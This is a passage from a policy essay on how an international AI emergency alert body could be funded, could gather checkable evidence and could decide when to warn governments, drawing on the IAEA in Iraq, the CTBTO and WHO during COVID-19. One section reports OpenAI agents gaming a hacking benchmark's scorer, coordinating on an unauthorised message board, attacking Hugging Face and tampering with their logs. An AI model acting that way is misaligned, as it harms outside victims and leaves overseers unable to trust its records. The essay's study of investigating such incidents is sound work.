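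In *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (2023), Mirko Heinzel, Ben Cormier and Bernhard Reinsberg studied 7,571 projects that the World Bank and five other organisations approved between 1990 and 2020. Earmarked funding was associated with lower cost-effectiveness and worse project performance, which they attributed largely to the extra reporting and supervision that donors required. Donors might also choose harder projects, but the researchers used a statistical technique meant to separate the effect of earmarking from the effect of project choice, at least for the World Bank.

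Development projects differ a good deal from emergency alerts, and neither study tested whether a donor had altered a warning. But the administrative burden would probably carry over. An alert office with 30 analysts and 20 earmarked grants would have to account for each grant separately and could not easily move an analyst from a quiet subject to an urgent one. A rule suspending all earmarks during an emergency would remove the restriction on moving analysts, if donors accepted it.

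### Money from companies and nuclear powers

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), in Geneva, opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in June 2026. UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026) describes the centre's work as research, dialogue and practical guidance, so it does not issue alerts. But rival states have already helped pay for it. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said in October that the centre had received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, the five recognised nuclear powers (Boston 25 News).

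The sums are probably small, judging by the whole institute's 2025 accounts, which predate the centre's opening. UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) lists $388,085 from Britain, $201,266 from France, $149,589 from the United States, $100,000 from Russia and $20,000 from China. China also finances a UN trust fund that gave the institute $102,146. In the same year, UNIDIR refunded $299,830 to the United States, about twice what the country contributed.

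The five governments' direct gifts came to about 8% of voluntary contributions, while the European Union and Germany gave about 36%. None of the five could do much damage by withdrawing its support. That support helps UNIDIR because no major power can easily dismiss the institute as a rival's tool. But $20,000 is a cheap way to stay involved, and it is weak evidence that Beijing would believe a warning. A sceptical Chinese or Russian official could also cite the European share as a reason for doubt.

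Only 7% of UNIDIR's donor revenue in 2025 was unearmarked, while 49% was softly earmarked and 44% tightly earmarked. The UN's regular budget contributed $786,442, most of which paid for the director and the executive officer. An alert body could likewise pay its head, and everyone who decides on alerts, only from assessed contributions. But a planned 20% cut to the UN's contribution threatened to affect the director's and executive officer's posts at UNIDIR.

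Microsoft gave UNIDIR $250,000 in 2025, more than the United States, Russia or China gave directly. The AI centre is now consulting technology companies as it drafts voluntary guidelines for responsible industry behaviour. This is sensible because the companies know how the systems work, and there is no evidence that Microsoft's gift affected the guidelines. But anyone who disliked the result could allege industry influence, as WHO's critics did in 2010.

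The risk would be greater for a body that issued alerts about its donors' products. WHO's rules on outside partners, adopted in 2016, generally forbid it to take money from a company with a direct commercial interest in the outcome of the project concerned. A similar rule for AI would bar the leading developers from paying for alerts. It should also cover gifts in kind. A body that tested models on one company's free computing power would depend on that company as much as if it had taken cash, and perhaps more, because the company could cut off access within hours.

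Governments could instead make developers pay a levy, perhaps based on the computing power they use. The European Medicines Agency gets most of its budget from fees that drug companies must pay, and a company cannot withhold its fee because it dislikes a decision. Developers could not withhold a levy either, but the body would still appear to depend on its funders. Since most of the largest developers are American, most of the money would come from American companies, and the US government would have to agree to collect it.

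### The withdrawal test

A founder can check how exposed a body is by asking how long it could keep working if its largest payer left. The calculation needs only two figures from the accounts:

months of cover = 12 × reserves ÷ largest payer's annual contribution

The table applies this to a body with an annual budget of $100 million. It assumes that the other members keep paying, that the body does not cut its spending, and that it may use its reserves for any purpose.

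| Who leaves | Annual loss | Reserves | Cover | Increase needed in the others' payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest payer | $22 million | $25 million | 13.6 months | 28% |
| Largest payer | $40 million | $10 million | 3 months | 67% |
| Two rivals, paying 22 and 20 | $42 million | $25 million | 7.1 months | 72% |

A secretariat with more than a year of cover gives its governing body time to meet, revise the scale of dues and find new donors. With three months of cover, its head would have to start dismissing staff almost at once, and would know this when deciding whether to issue an alert about the largest payer. The last row matters for AI because a quarrel between Washington and Beijing could drive both out, perhaps for opposite reasons.

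The test can make a body look safer than it is if its payers fall behind before they leave. The United States left WHO with two years of dues unpaid. If a payer of $22 million a year did the same here, reserves of $25 million would run out early in the second year, before the payer had formally left. A founder should therefore count how long reserves would last from the last payment received, and exclude any that donors have earmarked.

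UNIDIR's planned reserve would cover the loss of its largest funder for around a year. It plans to hold 15–20% of its annual budget in unearmarked money, and the European Union, its largest funder in 2025, provided about 16% of its revenue.

Founders can also protect the alert office separately. If the office costs $15 million of the $100 million, reserves of $25 million could fund it for 20 months even if every member stopped paying, though research and training would stop. The governing body would need a rule against spending this reserve on anything else, and members facing higher dues would be tempted to change that rule.

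A cap on any one payer's share would limit how much money the body could lose if that payer left. The UN caps the largest assessed share at 22% but does not cap voluntary contributions. An alert body could cap both. The cap would do the most harm just after a large payer left, because another government might offer to fill the whole gap and the body would have to refuse part of the money while dismissing staff.

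## Gathering evidence that rivals can check

Even a secretariat with secure funding gets most of its facts from others. In an AI emergency, the developer, its government and the victims would hold nearly all the evidence, and each would care what the alert said. The secretariat has to rely on them, but it can handle their information in a way that lets a suspicious government follow each step.

### Information from an interested party

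The staff should record who supplied each piece of information, when, how the supplier claims to have learned it and what the supplier stands to gain. They should look for a second source and test the claim against evidence the supplier does not control. They should publish what they tested, what they found and what they could not settle, so that a government that dislikes the result has to dispute the test.

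A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. Suppose a secretariat puts the chance that a laboratory has lost control of a model at 5%, and an intelligence service reports that this has happened. If the service is three times as likely to send such a report when the story is true as when it is false, the estimate should rise to about 14%. Matching, independent reports from two more services would raise it to 32% and then 59%. But if all three services heard the story from the same informant, the estimate should stay at 14%. Services rarely name their informants, so the secretariat should at least ask each service whether its report relies on another government's material.

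### The tubes and the Niger papers

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than the IAEA or American intelligence had believed. The IAEA destroyed or removed what it found. The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and the Security Council sent them back in November 2002 with wider powers. The IAEA, by then led by the Egyptian lawyer Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for nuclear work. A separate UN commission, UNMOVIC, led by ElBaradei's predecessor at the IAEA, Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and banned missiles.

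The American government was claiming that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most American intelligence agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but Iraq said they were for 81 mm rockets. The Americans also claimed that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The State Department's intelligence bureau had called the claims about African uranium "highly dubious" in October 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*.

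To test the Iraqi explanation for the tubes, inspectors visited rocket factories and stores, took samples, interviewed staff and read the purchase contracts. ElBaradei gave the Security Council an interim view on 27 January 2003, in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. He said the tubes seemed consistent with rockets and would not suit centrifuges without modification, but the agency was still investigating. He added that Iraq had broken a Council resolution just by trying to buy them. He also said the agency did not have enough information about the uranium and would appreciate more. He had found no evidence of a revived weapons programme, and asked for a few more months, which he called "a valuable investment in peace".

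The American government had held copies of papers describing the Niger deal since 9 October 2002, when an Italian journalist gave them to its embassy in Rome. The IAEA asked for evidence immediately after the State Department publicised the claim on 19 December. On 28 January, the day after ElBaradei's statement, President George W. Bush repeated the uranium claim in his State of the Union address and attributed it to the British government. The State Department answered the IAEA's request on 4 February, 47 days after publicising the claim, and warned that it could not confirm the reports.

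The agency compared the papers' format, contents and signatures with letters from Niger's government and concluded that the papers were forgeries. Outside experts agreed, and on 3 March, 27 days after the American reply, the agency informed the American mission in Vienna of its finding.

By the time ElBaradei reported again on 7 March, his staff had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites. The remaining question about the tubes was why a simple rocket would need such tight tolerances (the permitted deviations in a part's dimensions). According to the IAEA's text of the statement, its experts pieced together the answer from design documents, committee minutes and interviews. Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. Their copies worked badly, and one committee after another changed the specifications. A team of centrifuge manufacturing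 experts concluded that the tubes were "not likely" to be for centrifuges and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way.

ElBaradei told the Council that the Niger papers were "not authentic" and that the allegations based on them were unfounded. He said three months of inspections had found no "evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq, but he did not claim that none existed. His staff were still examining Iraq's purchases of magnets, which can be used in centrifuges. He did not name the states that had supplied the papers, but he explained what the agency had tested, how it had done so, and what remained unresolved.

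### The American reply and the later findings

The American secretary of state, Colin Powell, replied at the same meeting. He recalled that in 1991 the IAEA had been days away from deciding that Iraq had no nuclear programme, and he urged it to be cautious and "keep the books open" (United Nations, 2003). He also cited evidence from an unnamed European country that unguided rockets could not justify the tolerances Iraq wanted. This evidence at least addressed the test, but it did not explain why the committee minutes were wrong.

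Two days later Powell acknowledged that the Niger papers might be fake, and on 11 March the CIA's weapons analysts issued an assessment that did not dispute the IAEA's finding. But on 16 March, three days before the invasion began, Vice President Dick Cheney said on Meet the Press (2003), "I think Mr. ElBaradei frankly is wrong." He argued that the agency had consistently underestimated or missed what Saddam Hussein was doing.

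The American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, judged that Iraq had not worked on nuclear weapons design since 1991 and that rockets best explained the tubes. The WMD Commission, which Bush had appointed, reviewed the prewar intelligence in its *Case Study* (2005) and called the main American assessments "all wrong". The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Both bodies had American backing, so their agreement with ElBaradei is stronger evidence than praise from a critic of the war would be.

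The Niger story also shows how one source can look like several. The CIA's early reports came from a foreign intelligence service, widely reported to be Italy's. In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France had information on an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium and believed it. That information turned out to rest on the same forged papers. Britain said it had separate, reliable intelligence but never disclosed it. The WMD Commission noticed a similar problem in the president's daily briefings, where repeated reports from a single source looked like confirmation.

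### What Iraq can show about trust

The agency's finding was accurate and its tests were described in public, but it did not change what the American government did. The government may have discounted it for understandable reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials put the chance of a secret nuclear programme at 80% and, remembering 1991, thought inspectors would miss one half the time. If inspectors would report nothing in 95% of cases where no programme existed, a clean report should lower the officials' estimate to about 68%. If officials had thought inspectors would miss only one programme in ten, the same report should have lowered it to about 30%. This difference shows why Powell and Cheney talked about the agency's record.

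American analysts went further than this reasoning allows. They called Iraq's rocket explanation a "cover story", and the WMD Commission concluded that the analysts had built a theory that almost nothing could disprove. A clean report could not change the estimate of anyone who held such a theory.

It is hard to know how much distrust of the IAEA mattered. Washington had its own intelligence agencies and an army in the region, and Cheney argued that waiting would be worse than fighting. The IAEA's finding also covered only nuclear weapons. UNMOVIC still had unanswered questions about anthrax, nerve agent and missiles, so a government that fully believed ElBaradei could still have made a case for war. American officials stopped relying on the forged papers, which suggests that they could accept a specific finding without changing their policy.

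Other governments' reactions are not much better evidence of trust. France, Russia, China and Germany cited the inspections as a reason to delay an invasion, but they already opposed one. It would be stronger evidence if a government changed its position after a report it did not want. Cheney conceded in September 2003 that he had been wrong to claim that Iraq had reconstituted nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times (2003), but by then American forces had been searching Iraq for months.

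In a later interview on Meet the Press, he himself pointed to the access an international body had in Iran, and thought most people would not question it. When the interviewer reminded him that ElBaradei had been right about Iraq, he said he had not looked at it and would have to go back. A government shows little trust in a body if it cites that body only when the two agree.

The dispute over Iraq also concerned an all-clear, which is harder to demonstrate than an alarm. The IAEA had cautioned in 1999 that finding no indication of weapons was not the same as saying that none existed. To support an alarm, an AI alert body could sometimes show a skeptical government a copy of the escaped agent's code.

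### When inspections help a spy

Iraq had its own reasons to distrust inspectors. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched there for chemical and biological weapons and missiles from 1991, relied on experts lent by governments, and Saddam Hussein had long accused some of them of spying. In January 1999, Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had what he regarded as convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped the United States eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership's communications. Annan's spokesman denied that Annan had any such evidence. UNSCOM's head, the Australian Richard Butler, insisted that his inspectors had "never conducted spying for anybody", according to a press report archived by Global Policy Forum.

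The American government did confirm one eavesdropping operation. As Gellman later described it, UNSCOM used commercial scanners to pick up the low-powered radio messages with which Iraqis organised the hiding of weapons. This arguably belonged to the commission's job. In March 1999 the Post reported that American intelligence had run another operation for its own purposes. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, it gathered information unrelated to banned weapons and UNSCOM did not know about it. An American official told Gellman that the agencies did not want to depend on a multinational body that might stop operating as it had. The White House replied that everything it had done was to support UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

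Much of this account comes from anonymous officials, and UNSCOM's leaders denied knowing of the second operation. If they were telling the truth, the inspectors were victims of it, but that would hardly have reassured Baghdad. The Arms Control Association thought the reports might have "fatally undermined" the commission's credibility. RFE/RL reported that Russia and China called for Butler's replacement and that France wanted inspectors who were not on loan from governments. These demands followed the December air strikes as well as the spying reports, so the reports were not the only cause.

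The Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. Blix wanted intelligence to flow only one way, from governments to the commission. Even so, about a dozen governments had given information to UNMOVIC's Office for Outside Information by the end of February 2003.

An AI alert body could be misused in the same way. Software that monitors a laboratory's computers for escaped AI agents could also copy its research, and the government that wrote the software might want that research. The body should therefore own and run its monitoring tools, let the inspected state examine them beforehand, and record everyone who sees the data. Leaks can do more harm than exposing trade secrets. Iran alleges that IAEA inspection data reached the states that attacked it.

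### Why states hand over secrets

If the body refused all intelligence, it would have little chance of finding anything that a state or company wanted to hide, though refusing would be simpler. Acton (2014) judged in *International Verification and Intelligence* that sharing intelligence is risky for both spy agencies and international organisations, but critical to verifying arms agreements.

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson (2019) studied why states withhold evidence of other states' violations. A government often wants to expose a violation but fears revealing how it found out. A satellite photograph shows how sharp the satellite's cameras are, and a quotation from a private conversation can identify the informant. An organisation that can analyse such material and act on it without circulating it widely removes part of that fear. Carnegie and Carson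 gathered data on intelligence that states disclosed to the IAEA and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. When the agency became better at protecting secrets, its members shared more and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.

The first result is easier to accept than the second. Better secrecy plausibly leads to more sharing, but the number of secret facilities could have fallen for other reasons, such as closer inspections or the end of some countries' weapons ambitions. Carnegie and Carson also noted a drawback, which is that states with intelligence to share gain subtle leverage over the organisation because they decide what to tell it.

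If an AI alert body relied on intelligence tips from states, the United States and China would have the most leverage, because they can watch each other's laboratories more closely than other states can. Selective tips could skew the body's attention towards one country, much as earmarked money could. The body could counter this by sending both governments the same questions about each incident, and by using secret intelligence only to decide where to look, never as the proof in an alert. But if staff could find no other evidence to support a tip, they couldn't issue a warning, even if the emergency was real.

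*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, by Carnegie and Carson, argues that publicising violations often weakens the rules, because states learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. A public list of every AI escape could persuade each government that its rivals are careless and that being cautious is foolish. This argument is stronger against publishing minor incidents than against warning of an emergency that requires many governments to act.

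### Shared sensors and a disputed test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, by contrast, lets states that have signed the treaty receive both its raw measurements and its processed lists of events. The measurements come from a worldwide network of stations that record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and air, and radioactive particles. Under the treaty, these states judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

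On 6 February 2026 the American under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. KION reported that the alleged test had a yield "in the hundreds of tons". But NTD's *US Releases New Details on Alleged 2020 Chinese Nuclear Test* quoted him using that figure for tests China was preparing, so the size of the 2020 event was less clear than some coverage suggested.

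The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, responded the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on that date, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, added that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

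On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, put the event at magnitude 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. He claimed that China had hidden the test by "decoupling", which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* noted that the station that recorded the event, in southern Kazakhstan, belonged to the CTBTO's network. Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, described the signal as a tiny earthquake. A second statement by Floyd (2026) confirmed two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time Yeaw had given, and put them far below the 500-tonne level. NTD reported the CTBTO's view that the data did not allow firm conclusions.

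Each side used the CTBTO against the other. The American case relied on one of the CTBTO's stations. On 11 February, before Floyd's second statement, China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited Floyd's first statement to refute the charge, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The two governments were arguing about what caused the signal, and after the second statement Beijing would have found it hard to call the signal an American invention.

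The first statement supported China less strongly than it seems to. Suppose a government thought a secret test was 20% likely and believed the network would detect a test this small only 10% of the time. If the network detected nothing, the government should lower its estimate only to about 18%. For a larger test that the network would detect 95% of the time, it should lower its estimate to about 1%. Floyd was right to publish the network's detection limit along with the result, since readers need both to interpret a failure to detect a test.

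The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM 2026) thought the dispute was hard to resolve objectively because of the years that had passed since 2020 and the lack of on-site inspections. The treaty allows such inspections only once it is in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. The shared data therefore showed what the station recorded but not what happened underground. States also had to interpret the data themselves, though many have few seismologists, and reporters still wanted the organisation's verdict. An AI alert body that sent out only raw logs would probably face the same demand quickly.

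### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The independent investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is the nearest AI equivalent of an inspection. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended.

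OpenAI put about 1,200 agents in separate test environments and gave them a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents used an unauthorised message board. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), they found a universal way to cheat on the benchmark within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the program that scored their answers.

The outside investigators seem to have improved on OpenAI's explanation. In July, OpenAI said its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the benchmark's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. A foreign government would care about the difference, because an agent gaming its own test is easier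 to tell from a deliberate attack than one that steals whatever it can use.

The investigators also had to doubt the logs. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents tried to tamper with them, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were false. A secretariat that received an agent's own record of its actions would therefore have to treat both the agent and its developer as interested parties.

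The report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This lets a company keep its secrets while someone who has seen the original confirms whether the redactions matter. But investigators can only vouch for what they saw, and OpenAI had decided that the incident ran from 7 to 13 July. They could have missed relevant events outside those dates even if OpenAI had redacted nothing.

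A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong complained about the "extremely restrictive terms" of access. They wanted a neutral investigator with editorial independence and the kind of access that America's transport accident board gets, and thought the law should require this for serious incidents. METR has proposed that companies log such incidents and that independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation. Neither proposal addresses the investigators' nationality. METR, Redwood and OpenAI are all American, so a Chinese official could accept every figure in the report and still wonder which questions the investigators didn't ask.

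### What could serve as shared data for AI

No network of sensors records AI escapes the way seismometers record explosions. The evidence is in the files of the model's developer and its victims, and some of these files would be easier for a rival to check than others.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What a rival could check | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of the agents' actions | The developer | Whether anyone changed them after a given time | Training methods and unreleased products |
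| Server and network records | The victims | Whether times and commands match the developer's logs | Weak points in the victims' systems |
| Malicious code the agents left behind | The victims and security firms | What the code does, by running it in isolation | A ready-made attack tool |
| The model itself | The developer | Whether the behaviour recurs in a new test | The developer's most valuable secret |

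The victims' records are probably the best starting point, because the developer does not control them. If OpenAI had denied responsibility in July, Hugging Face's servers would still have held traces of the intruders. Matching the victims' records against the developer's would serve the same purpose as the IAEA's comparison of the Niger papers with real government letters.

Developers could make their logs more credible with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. A company could send the secretariat a hash of its agents' logs every hour without revealing their contents. If the secretariat later received the logs, it could check whether anyone had edited them since the hashes were sent. But it could not tell from the hashes whether an agent had falsified an entry beforehand, or whether the company had left a whole system out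 of the log.

The secretariat has to limit what each audience sees to protect secrets. It could publish when the attacks happened, what kinds of systems they hit and how to recognise the agents, since every government needs this information to defend itself. It could withhold working attack code until the victims had fixed the weakness. Experts nominated by member states could read the logs on the secretariat's premises, while the model would stay on the developer's premises.

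Washington would probably not let Chinese government experts read OpenAI's logs, even in Geneva, and Beijing would object just as strongly to American experts reading a Chinese company's logs. Both governments might accept experts from third countries. A rival could also write tests for those experts to run and receive only the answers. Beijing could ask, for example, whether any instruction reached the agents from outside the company during the attack, and whether a second set of logs gave the same result. Beijing would then have chosen the question itself, though a finding of no such instruction would still have the weakness of every all-clear.

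## Deciding when to issue an alert

Evidence of an emergency usually arrives in pieces, so the secretariat has to decide when it has enough to warn other governments. Waiting for more evidence reduces the risk of a false alarm, but the alert may then come too late to be useful. If the rules don't specify the timing, a suspicious government can interpret any delay as a favour to its rival. Founders can settle much of this in advance by deciding who may start a review, how long it may take, how much evidence an alert needs, whether the affected state may object, and whether alerts come in levels.

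When COVID-19 appeared, the International Health Regulations already had rules on most of these points.

### WHO's rules in 2020

A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event on its territory might be an international emergency. For a few diseases, including SARS and new subtypes of human influenza, it must report even a single case. For everything else, officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could cross borders and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO.

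WHO can also start a review on its own. Its staff may see a press report or receive a message from another government, and ask the affected state to confirm it. The state must send a first reply within 24 hours. If it refuses WHO's help, WHO may share what it knows with other governments when the danger is great enough, but it cannot send investigators uninvited.

The affected state can present its case to the Emergency Committee, the outside experts who advise the director-general on a PHEIC, but cannot veto the decision. In 2020 the regulations set no deadline for the committee and allowed only two outcomes, a PHEIC or no PHEIC.

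### From the first report to the word "pandemic"

Most of these dates come from PAHO's *Timeline of WHO's Response to COVID-19* (2020), an account from WHO's regional office for the Americas.

| Date | Days since 31 December | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | 0 | WHO's office in China finds a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission |
| 1–2 January 2020 | 1–2 | WHO asks China for information, then asks again |
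| 3 January | 3 | Chinese officials send information |
| 5 January | 5 | WHO alerts all member states through a restricted system and publishes its first outbreak report |
| 11 January | 11 | WHO announces that China has sent it the virus's genetic sequence |
| 14 January | 14 | WHO tweets that Chinese investigators have found no clear evidence of spread between people |
| 20–21 January | 20–21 | A WHO team visits Wuhan |
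| 22–23 January | 22–23 | The Emergency Committee splits, and WHO declares no emergency |
| 28 January | 28 | Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus meets President Xi in Beijing |
| 30 January | 30 | Tedros declares a PHEIC |
| 11 March | 71 | Tedros calls the outbreak a pandemic |

According to WHO, its own staff found the notice about the outbreak on 31 December, and Chinese officials sent information only after two requests. Even so, people often describe that date as the day China reported the outbreak.

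The Emergency Committee met by teleconference for less than eight hours over 22 and 23 January. On the second day Chinese officials reported 557 confirmed cases, 17 deaths, and fourth-generation cases in Wuhan, meaning the virus had passed from person to person several times in a row. The committee heard a preliminary estimate that each patient infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others, according to WHO's meeting statement (2020). The statement put the share of patients who had died at 4%, though 17 out of 557 is 3%.

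The committee's chair, Didier Houssin, told reporters that half the members wanted to declare an emergency (Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020)). Several others thought it was too early for an alert that was "restrictive and binary". The committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. Tedros could have declared an emergency anyway, but he accepted the advice not to. A few days later, WHO admitted an error in its risk assessment and raised the risk level to high, according to *Timeline COVID-19* from Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare.

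When the committee met again on 30 January, China had 7,711 confirmed cases, about fourteen times as many as a week earlier, though wider testing probably explains part of the rise. For the rest of the world, the *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020) reports 83 cases in 18 countries, but WHO's later timeline reports 98. The committee now agreed that this was an emergency. It advised against travel and trade restrictions, and asked governments to see the declaration "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China".

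When WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, the word had no legal effect because the International Health Regulations did not then use it as a category. WHO's highest formal alarm had already been in force for 41 days.

### The American charges

Trump suspended American payments to WHO in April 2020. On 18 May he sent Tedros a letter threatening to make the freeze permanent and reconsider American membership unless WHO committed to "major substantive improvements" within 30 days (Trump, 2020). Eleven days later, he announced that he was cutting ties.

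One charge was that WHO relied on Chinese data. Trump quoted WHO's tweet of 14 January and said it repeated China's claim that the virus "could not be transmitted between humans". The tweet reported only that investigators had found no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission, and at a briefing the same day WHO said limited transmission was "certainly possible". Still, governments that saw only the tweet received the more reassuring message.

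Trump also accused Tedros of praising China's "transparency" while the country punished doctors and withheld information. NPR's *Fact-Checking And Assessing Trump's Letter Of Rebuke To WHO* (2020) pointed out that Trump himself had thanked Xi for his transparency on 24 January. Trump's inconsistency does not answer the charge, because governments expect more impartiality from the head of WHO than from each other's presidents.

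The charge about Taiwan was that its officials had told WHO by 31 December that the virus was spreading between people, and that WHO had suppressed this, probably for political reasons. Taiwan's health ministry published the email its officials had sent. In it, they cited news reports of at least seven cases of atypical pneumonia, wrote that patients had been "isolated for treatment" and asked WHO for any relevant information. They did not mention spread between people. Taiwanese officials later argued that any health professional would take isolation as a hint of such spread, but WHO had found the Wuhan notice the same day, so the email added little.

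Taiwan had a stronger complaint about access, because WHO sent its detailed notice on 5 January through a restricted system open to member states, and Taiwan was not one. An AI alert body could give technical contacts in non-member territories the same notices as members without settling the territories' political status, though China would probably object.

Trump argued that WHO's travel advice had led other governments to delay restrictions that would have saved lives. The United States announced its own limits on travellers from China on 31 January, the day after the committee advised against such measures (Congressional Research Service, *COVID-19 and China*, 2020). WHO advised against them because governments that expect travel bans may hide outbreaks. That reasoning would protect any country, but in this case it suited China, which Trump accused of pressing other governments to lift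 their restrictions.

He contrasted this with 2003, when Director-General Gro Harlem Brundtland advised against travel to southern China during the SARS outbreak and openly criticised Beijing. Her legal powers were no stronger than Tedros's, because the current regulations, which strengthened WHO's position, came later.

The most serious charge was that Xi had "reportedly pressured" Tedros on 21 January not to declare an emergency and that Tedros gave in the next day. Trump offered no evidence in the letter, and WHO denied that the two men had spoken that day. The committee's even split is a simpler explanation, but it does not rule out pressure, because outsiders cannot see why each expert took the position they did. Trump also wrote, wrongly, that WHO had ignored reports in the medical journal The Lancet from early December. The journal replied that it had published its first papers on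 the virus on 24 January.

### WHO's defence and the recordings

Tedros said in April 2020 that WHO had "sounded the alarm early". When he declared the emergency, there were just over 80 cases and no deaths outside China (UN News, 2020). WHO also argued that it depended on China's cooperation. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, who co-chaired the later independent review, supported this defence, telling reporters that "all WHO can do is ask and hope to be invited in", according to Health Policy Watch.

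In June 2020 the Associated Press (AP) published an investigation based partly on recordings of WHO's internal meetings. The Los Angeles Times ran the story as *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020). AP found that WHO publicly thanked China for sharing the virus's genetic sequence "immediately", although Chinese laboratories had held it for more than a week. Three government laboratories had the sequence by 3 January. According to Health Policy Watch's summary of the findings, *WHO Officials Faced ‘Considerable Frustration’ With China’s Delays*, China also held back detailed case data for at least two weeks.

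In the recordings, the epidemiologist Maria Van Kerkhove complained that WHO was "going on very minimal information". WHO's top official in China, Gauden Galea, said the authorities were giving WHO information 15 minutes before it appeared on state television. AP interpreted the recordings as showing that officials praised China in public to coax out more data (The Pioneer). The recordings came from a longtime source who was terrified of exposure (Associated Press), so outsiders cannot check what else the officials said. But the officials made these remarks during the events, so the remarks are better evidence than explanations that officials gave later.

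The recordings weaken the claim that WHO was colluding with China, because they show its staff pressing for data that China was withholding. They also show that WHO described China to governments as more open than its own staff believed it was. The committee's statement of 30 January credited China with sharing the sequence "quickly". A health ministry that believed this would have overestimated how much WHO knew. WHO could have used the same statement to thank China for what it had sent and list what it had not yet sent. China might then have sent less, which WHO was trying to avoid.

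### Slow or biased

In May 2020 the World Health Assembly asked for an independent review. Tedros chose Johnson Sirleaf and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, to lead it, and both had previous ties to WHO (Cheng and Keaten 2021, *Panel concludes China, WHO should have acted quicker to stop pandemic*). The Independent Panel's members included the Chinese physician Zhong Nanshan and the American Mark Dybul.

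The Independent Panel's interim report of January 2021 criticised Chinese authorities for not acting more forcefully. China's delegate protested that the panel was judging early decisions unfairly and pointed out that China had closed off Wuhan when other countries had reported only seven cases. The final report that May, the Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021), called the notification and declaration procedures "much too slow". The panel concluded that WHO could have declared an emergency on 22 January (The Week (2021)). It also called February "a lost month", in which many more countries could have acted.

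According to these findings, the causes of the delay changed over time. Until about 20 January, the main obstacle was missing information, for which the Chinese government was largely responsible. On 22 and 23 January, the committee knew, partly from China's presentation, that the virus was spreading between people. The remaining obstacles were the experts' caution and a rule that allowed only a yes-or-no decision. After 30 January, the delay was mostly due to governments that had already received WHO's highest alert.

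Comparing how WHO treated other governments would help to tell slowness from bias towards China. WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare a PHEIC until August, more than four months later, so it has been slower when a poor country was at the centre. It may also have deferred to a rich European country. Cheng and Keaten write that the man who wrote a withdrawn WHO report on Italy's response to COVID-19 said he had warned his superiors against letting political concerns suppress it.

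These cases suggest that WHO is generally slow and defers to whichever government controls its access. They do not rule out extra favour towards China, because no equally powerful government was withholding data about a new virus at the same time. But this deference is a problem even if WHO shows it to every state, because the most secretive state gets the gentlest treatment.

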